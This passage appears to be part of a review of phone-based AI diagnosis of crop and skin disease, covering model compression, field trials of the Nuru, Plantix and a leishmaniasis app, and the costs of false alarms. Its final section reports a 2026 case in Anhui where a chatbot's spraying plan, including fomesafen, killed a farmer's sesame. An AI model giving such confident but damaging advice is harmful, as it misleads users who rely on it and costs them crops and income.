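| Version | Memory for weights (GiB) | ROUGE-L | Exact match (%) | Time for a 64-token answer (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 3.96 | 78.18 | 33.64 | 1.54 |
| 8-bit, round-to-nearest | 2.65 | 78.04 | 33.53 | 1.04 |
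| 4-bit, round-to-nearest | 2.01 | 76.44 | 30.79 | 0.78 |
| 4-bit, AWQ | 2.01 | 77.11 | 31.95 | 0.78 |

Choosing a smaller model saved more memory than quantisation did. After fine-tuning, LLaVA-1.5-7B reached the same ROUGE-L score as the smaller model, but even its 4-bit version needed 4.20 GiB, more than the smaller model needed at 16 bits.

Wagle and colleagues report that the 4-bit AWQ version keeps 98.6% of the original answer quality. That figure is a ratio of ROUGE-L scores, which depend more on shared wording than on a correct diagnosis. Exact match, which penalizes any difference, fell by 5% with AWQ and 8.5% with round-to-nearest, relative to the 16-bit version. Neither measure shows how many diagnoses changed. Wagle and colleagues leave expert evaluation and trials with growers to future work.

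Their comparison also kept the visual encoder at 16 bits in every version, so the results do not show the effect of compressing it too. It limited Qwen to 256 visual tokens per image throughout. In a photograph of 3,000 by 3,000 pixels, each token covers a square nearly 190 pixels wide. For small lesions, that limit could easily matter more than the rounding of weights.

The device was a Jetson AGX Orin, a compact computer with 64 GB of memory that a phone or laptop can reach over a local network. Wagle and colleagues cite an earlier test in which LLaVA-1.5-7B, with its language model quantized to 4 bits, needed about 20 seconds per answer on such a device and about 330 seconds on a smartphone.

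#### Blur and confidence in compressed models

Erol (2026), in *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models*, compared a 4-bit version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B with SmolVLM2-500M, a much smaller 16-bit model, on everyday images. The blur test used 100 images that both models had answered correctly, and blur lowered each model's accuracy to 97%. The 16-bit version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 97% with and without blur, which Erol reads as a sign that quantisation makes the model more sensitive to blur.

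The 4-bit and 16-bit versions of Qwen each got 97 of the 100 blurred images right. The 4-bit version scored higher before the images were blurred only because Erol had selected images that it answered correctly. The test gives no evidence that quantisation harms accuracy, but with 100 images and one level of blur, it could not rule out a small effect.

More worryingly, the 4-bit Qwen model answered 55.6% of 2,000 general questions correctly, yet its answers had an average probability of 0.999. No confidence threshold could separate its errors from its correct answers. Erol did not measure the 16-bit version's confidence, so quantisation may not be the cause. Developers should still check the compressed model's confidence against its accuracy, because offline users have no expert or second model to turn to.

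SmolVLM2 had a different weakness. When Erol asked whether it was true that an object was not in the picture, and the object was there, the model wrongly said "yes" in 98–100% of cases. The 4-bit Qwen model made this mistake in 14% of cases on one dataset and about half on the other. An app built on such a small model should avoid negative questions like "Is it true that this leaf has no blight?"

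### Guided capture and added context

In guided capture, the app gives the user instructions before or while they take the photograph, such as to move closer, tap the lesion to focus, or shade the leaf from direct sun. Unlike rejecting a poor image afterwards, this guidance comes while the plant or patient is still in front of the camera.

The right distance depends on the model. If a photograph covers a width *F* of leaf and the model shrinks it to *N* pixels across, a lesion of width *w* ends up *Nw/F* pixels wide. For the lesion to span at least *p* pixels, the user has to keep

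$$F \le \frac{Nw}{p}$$

A 3-millimetre spot will be at least as wide as a 14-pixel patch only if the photograph covers at most 11 centimetres of leaf for a model that works at 512 pixels, or under 5 centimetres for one that works at 224. A cheap phone may not focus that closely. The app should also ask for a second photograph of the whole plant, because a close-up doesn't show which leaves are affected.

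Photo guidance helps only if users know which part is sick and follow the instructions. It also changes what the photographs look like. A model trained on casual pictures may be less reliable on extreme close-ups, so developers need to test it on guided photographs as well.

Besides the crop, location and season, an app can ask about the history of the symptoms, which may point to a cause that photographs don't show. For example, if several kinds of plants develop twisted leaves within days of nearby spraying, herbicide is a more likely cause than infection.

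The same information can also mislead a model. Suppose a photograph fits a newly arrived disease ten times better than a familiar one, but the familiar disease is fifty times as common in regional records. A model that combines the two correctly will still favour the familiar disease by 5 to 1, and will probably miss the first cases of the outbreak. Errors in the context also cause wrong diagnoses. In the Yale study, referral notes raised overall accuracy but also turned some correct diagnoses into wrong ones.

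A service can guard against this by running the diagnosis with and without the context. If the two answers differ, an agronomist or doctor should look at the case.

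## Trials with real users and the cost of a wrong answer

Most of the studies described so far tested models on photographs that researchers had already collected. In a trial with real users, health workers or farmers take the photographs themselves, so the results also reflect how they hold the phone and which diseases they encounter. A good trial would also record what they do with the model's answer.

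### A leishmaniasis app in the Brazilian Amazon

Cutaneous leishmaniasis is a parasitic infection, spread by sandflies, that causes sores and lumps on the skin. In *Feasibility study of an AI-powered mobile app to support cutaneous leishmaniasis diagnosis*, Okita, Pinheiro and colleagues (2026) tested an app that runs offline on a phone and is meant to help community health workers decide whom to refer. One network checks the photograph for blur, and the app prompts the user to take another if necessary. A second network outlines the lesion, and a CNN then classifies it. The user sees one of two messages: the lesion appears to be leishmaniasis, or it does not.

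Between November 2024 and January 2025, health professionals and community health workers used the app at two specialist centres in the Amazon and photographed 386 lesions on 217 adults. A specialist diagnosed each patient from their history and, where needed, laboratory tests such as a culture or a search for the parasite in scrapings. The researchers excluded 32 duplicates, 3 poor-quality images and 145 images without a final diagnosis, which left 206 lesions.

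| Final diagnosis | Flagged as leishmaniasis | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Leishmaniasis | 85 | 7 |
| Another disease, included in training | 26 | 19 |
| Another disease, absent from training | 48 | 21 |

The app flagged 92% of the leishmaniasis lesions but also 65% of the other lesions. A flag was therefore not very informative, because 53% of the flagged lesions were leishmaniasis, compared with 45% of all the lesions. Of the lesions it did not flag, 15% were leishmaniasis.

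Okita and colleagues attribute the false alarms partly to diseases that the model had never seen. The app flagged those more often (70%, compared with 58% for diseases it had trained on), but with so few lesions the difference could be due to chance. Most of the problem remains when the unfamiliar diseases are excluded. False alarms were especially common for leprosy and sporotrichosis, a fungal infection that can look very much like leishmaniasis.

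The archive results contradict each other, so it is hard to tell how much accuracy the app lost between the archive photographs and the clinic. Okita and colleagues report 81% accuracy, 76% sensitivity and 49% specificity, but accuracy is a weighted average of the other two and cannot be higher than both. If the accuracy and sensitivity are right and half the test images showed leishmaniasis, the specificity was about 86%. It would then have fallen by half in the clinic, to 42%, even for diseases included in training. The archive images also came mainly from the same two centres, so a clinic elsewhere could see a larger drop.

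#### Failed photographs and later decisions

The researchers do not report how often the blur check asked for another photograph. They excluded three images for poor quality, but those were only the ones that were still a problem after the check. They also excluded lesions on the scalp, where hair gets in the way, and lesions altered by treatment or a biopsy, though a village health worker would see both. A bigger gap is that they excluded 38% of the images because they had no diagnosis, and the app may have done better or worse on those.

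The trial also does not show whether the app changes who gets treatment. The patients had already reached a specialist centre, and a specialist diagnosed them regardless of the app's answer. Of the seven users who filled in a questionnaire, six found the app easy or very easy to use, but only three thought it made triage and referral moderately easier. Three others thought it made them slightly easier, and one saw no benefit. The users' suggestions included guidance on taking the photographs.

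The study also lacks a comparison with health workers who sort lesions without the app. If these workers already recognize most leishmaniasis, an app that flags two thirds of other lesions could make referrals worse.

### Nuru and the claim of twice human accuracy

PlantVillage Nuru is a free app that diagnoses cassava plants from their leaves and works offline. Penn State University developed it with the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and several agricultural research centres. David Hughes, the founder of PlantVillage, claims that AI is "twice as accurate as humans in diagnosing pests and diseases". The International Potato Center article that quotes him, *Is that late blight?” Don’t know?*, gives no data to support this.

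The closest published test is by Mrisho, Mbilinyi and colleagues (2020), in *Accuracy of a Smartphone-Based Object Detection Model, PlantVillage Nuru*. It is not independent, since Hughes and Nuru's lead engineer are among the authors. The researchers showed 170 leaf images to six groups of ten people in Tanzania and asked them to identify two viral diseases, mosaic disease and brown streak disease, and damage by green mites. Ten cassava experts had agreed on the correct answers.

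| Group | Trained on cassava pests and diseases (%) | Not trained (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 86 | 21 |
| Agricultural extension officers | 49 | 32 |
| Farmers | 23 | 12 |

Extension officers advise farmers, usually on behalf of the government. Nuru, a CNN, averaged 65% on the same images, twice the score of the untrained officers and about five times that of the untrained farmers. Its score was only a third higher than the trained officers' score and well below that of the trained researchers. Hughes's claim is therefore fair for one group but wrong for specialists.

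The format probably put the farmers at a disadvantage. They had 15 seconds for each projected image and had to write down a code, whereas on their own land they could turn the leaf over and look at the rest of the plant. Nuru's score also depended on the version and the phone. The 2018 version averaged 40% across four phones, with a range of 30% to 54%. The 2020 version scored 62–68% on five phones. The Tecno Camon CM was in both tests and went from 34% to 68%, so most of that gain must have come from the software.

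#### One leaf or six

The researchers tested the 2018 version of Nuru in the field on 50 plants that experts had diagnosed, using six leaves from each. It correctly diagnosed 49% of single leaves, but only 21% of those from plants with brown streak. Mild symptoms were much harder to recognize than clear ones. For mosaic disease, Nuru recognized 83% of leaves from plants with moderate symptoms and 37% from plants with mild ones.

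Part of the reason is that a sick plant can have healthy-looking leaves. Brown streak shows mostly on the lower leaves and mite damage on the upper ones. When Mrisho and colleagues combined the results from three upper and three lower leaves, Nuru correctly diagnosed 93% of plants with mosaic disease, 93% with mite damage and 73% with brown streak. The app now recommends that users check three upper and three lower leaves.

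Checking more leaves also gives the app more chances to raise a false alarm. It was right about 90% of the leaves from symptomless plants. If it judged a plant diseased whenever it flagged one leaf, and its errors were independent, it would wrongly flag

$$1 - 0.9^6 \approx 47\%$$

of healthy plants after six leaves. The real figure may be much lower, because errors on the same plant tend to go together and the app may weigh the leaves differently. The test included only five symptomless plants, too few to settle it.

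A later project gave 30 extension officers from Tanzania and Zambia the app, phones and training, according to *Scaling of digital extension tools (PlantVillage NURU app)*. Both the officers and the app often misdiagnosed green mite damage, for which the six-leaf result had been 93%. Nuru's lead engineer told PotatoPro, in *Smartphone app Nuru helps farmers control potato and sweetpotato diseases*, that the app's cassava diagnoses had improved significantly since the 2020 study, but the article gives no new figure.

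Hughes also describes Nuru as mainly educational. Mrisho and colleagues tested this in western Kenya, where conventional training raised extension officers' scores from 35% to 50%. Two weeks of using Nuru then left the average almost unchanged, at 50.5% compared with 49.9%, so the officers were no better prepared to catch the app's mistakes.

### Plantix, and the help farmers would otherwise have

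Rob Strey, co-founder of Plantix, a commercial app with most of its users in India, claims that the app is more than 90% accurate and that human experts are 60–70% accurate. His figures appear in *Detecting and managing crop pests and diseases with AI*, an article from GSMA, the mobile industry's trade association. The article cites no study and does not define "expert". The definition matters because people with the job title of researcher scored from 21% to 86% in the Nuru test, depending on their training in cassava.

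A field study of Plantix, *Biotic Yield Losses in the Southern Amazon, Brazil*, was conducted jointly with the app's maker, so it is not an independent check either. Weak evidence is a common problem for such apps. *GranoScan*, a paper on a wheat app, notes that the vast majority of free crop apps have no peer-reviewed publication supporting them.

The missing evidence matters more when a tool handles many images. Plantix can process up to 250,000 images a day, according to GSMA. At that volume, a model with 90% accuracy would still give 25,000 wrong diagnoses a day.

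But many farmers have little access to experts. GSMA reports one extension officer for every 1,093 farms in Kenya and every 1,162 in India, while the FAO recommends one for every 400. A farmer who would otherwise rely on their own judgement could benefit from Nuru even though a cassava specialist would do better. A phone can also help the farmer reach a specialist. *Plant pest surveillance*, a review, describes services that send the farmer's photograph to a human expert.

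Better diagnoses help only if farmers act on them and the treatment works. ATAI's *Improving farmers’ access to digital extension for pest and disease management* describes a pilot study that introduces Nuru to Kenyan farmer groups to test whether it can improve their knowledge, productivity and income. According to ATAI, there is little evidence so far on what such tools achieve.

### What false alarms and missed cases cost

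Suppose an app checks 2,000 plants, of which 5% are diseased. On clear photographs, its sensitivity is 90% and its specificity is 95%. On poor photographs, these fall to 70% and 85%.

| | Clear photographs | Poor photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Diseased plants detected | 90 | 70 |
| Diseased plants missed | 10 | 30 |
| Healthy plants flagged | 95 | 285 |
| Share of alarms that are true | 49% | 20% |
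| Share of unflagged plants that are diseased | 0.6% | 1.8% |

Even with clear photographs, about half the alarms are false, because healthy plants outnumber diseased ones by 19 to 1. The Amazon app would have the same problem outside a specialist centre. If only 5% of 2,000 lesions were leishmaniasis and the app's error rates stayed the same, it would flag about 92 true cases and 1,230 other lesions, so only 7% of its alarms would be true, compared with 53% in the trial.

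Whether that is acceptable depends on what each kind of error costs. Let *F* be the harm of acting on a healthy plant or person, *M* the harm of failing to act on a diseased one, and *p* the probability of disease after the app's answer. Acting does less harm on average when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, which is the same as

$$p > \frac{F}{F+M}$$

The right-hand side is the threshold for action. The costs below are invented, but they show how far apart the thresholds can be.

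**A contagious crop disease** calls for a low threshold. Farmers control cassava viruses by pulling up infected plants early and taking cuttings for the next crop only from healthy ones, so a missed plant can infect its neighbours and next year's field. If a needless removal loses one plant and a missed infection leads to the loss of nine, the threshold is 10%. Both kinds of alarm in the table exceed it. Removing every flagged plant would reduce the total loss from 900 plants to 185 with clear photographs and to 555 with poor ones.

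Even with a low threshold, a model cannot detect an infection that causes no visible symptoms. When Mrisho and colleagues tested cassava plants in the laboratory, 9 of the 44 that carried brown streak viruses had shown no symptoms that experts could recognize.

**Spraying pesticide for a mild disease** calls for a high threshold, because spraying costs money, can harm people and useful insects, and encourages resistance. If a needless spray does twice as much harm as leaving a minor leaf spot untreated, the threshold is about 67%. Alarms from clear and poor photographs both fall below it. Spraying every flagged plant would do twice as much total harm as never spraying if the photographs are clear, and six times as much if they are poor. The app is therefore useful for the first decision but harmful for this one, even though its accuracy is the same. The farmer should get a second opinion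 before spraying.

A delayed cancer referral can lead to a death, while a needless one takes up an appointment and causes some worry. Imagine that the table describes 2,000 patients with suspicious moles, and that missing a cancer is 99 times as bad as a needless referral. Patients should then be referred if their chance of cancer is above 1%. With clear photographs, the patients whom the app does not flag have a 0.6% chance of cancer and could reasonably stay at home. With poor photographs their chance is 1.8%, so they need a referral too, and the app's answer makes no difference. But if the clinic is full, referring everyone makes people with cancer wait behind people without it.

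The Amazon app reports only whether a lesion appears to be leishmaniasis, which creates another risk for these patients. It wrongly flagged about a third of the skin cancers as leishmaniasis, which would at least send the patient to a doctor. For the rest, it correctly reported that the lesion did not appear to be leishmaniasis. That counts as a success in the study, but a patient could easily take it as good news. General VLMs are no safer for this purpose, since GPT-4.1 missed more than 60% of the severe conditions when given only hospital photographs.

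Developers can lower the score at which a model flags a case, so that it misses fewer cases but also flags more healthy plants or people. This cannot make up for poor photographs, which increase both kinds of error in the table, because changing the cut-off reduces one kind only by increasing the other.

### The sesame crop in Chuzhou

In July 2026, a 67-year-old farmer in Chuzhou, in the Chinese province of Anhui, lost 150 mu (about 10 hectares) of sesame after following a chatbot's spraying plan. The most detailed account is 凤凰网's *安徽67岁农民误信AI喷错除草剂，150亩芝麻苗一夜枯萎* (2026), whose reporter read the chat log. The farmer, identified only by his surname, Wu, had been asking the chatbot about fertilizer and pesticides for more than a year. He was sceptical at first, but the answers seemed sound and he came to rely on them completely.

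He told the chatbot that he wanted to spray by drone, according to Asia Business Daily's *Sesame Died Before the Weeds*. On 10 July it gave him a full plan for controlling weeds and insects, with two herbicides and two insecticides. By the day after spraying, the sesame was dying faster than the weeds.

One of the herbicides was fomesafen, which kills broad-leaved weeds in soybean fields. Sesame is also broad-leaved. A local pesticide dealer told the reporter that fomesafen must not be used on sesame, and an agricultural technician said that even in other crops it must be aimed at the weeds, not sprayed over the whole field. The chatbot also blamed fomesafen when Wu asked what had gone wrong, but its explanation adds little to theirs.

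Some details are less certain. Diario UNO's *Perdió 25 hectáreas de cultivos en agricultura* notes that no independent investigation has shown that fomesafen alone destroyed the crop, and that the loss of about 150,000 yuan (roughly 22,000 US dollars) is Wu's own estimate. 百姓关注's *农户照搬AI方案致百亩芝麻一夜枯萎* (2026) identifies the chatbot as Doubao, but other reports don't name it. OECD's *AI-Generated Pesticide Advice Destroys 150 Acres of Sesame in Anhui* (2026), an entry in an international incident database, has an AI-generated summary that replaces mu with acres without converting the number, which makes the field six times too large.

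Wu had reportedly asked for a spraying plan, not a diagnosis from a photograph, so the case does not show how well chatbots read images. It is relevant because many photo services also recommend a treatment, and that advice can be wrong even when the diagnosis is right. In the study of farmers' maize photographs, most of the VLM's diagnoses were acceptable but most of its treatment advice was not. The Amazon and Nuru trials did not follow patients or crops after the diagnosis, so they cannot show how often a misread photograph leads to such damage.

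Several safeguards existed in Chuzhou, but none stopped Wu from spraying the mixture by drone. Small print at the top of the chat warned that AI answers could be wrong and needed checking. Wu told the reporter that he had never noticed it, and that a reminder in the plan itself would have stopped him. 百姓关注 reports that Anhui also runs a public hotline, 12316, where agricultural specialists answer questions about pesticides, and that local technicians can visit the field. Wu consulted no technician and did not try the mixture on a small area first, according to IBTimes UK's *Farmer Follows AI App's Pesticide Advice*. Since the damage appeared within a day, spraying one row and waiting until the next morning would probably have saved the rest of the field.
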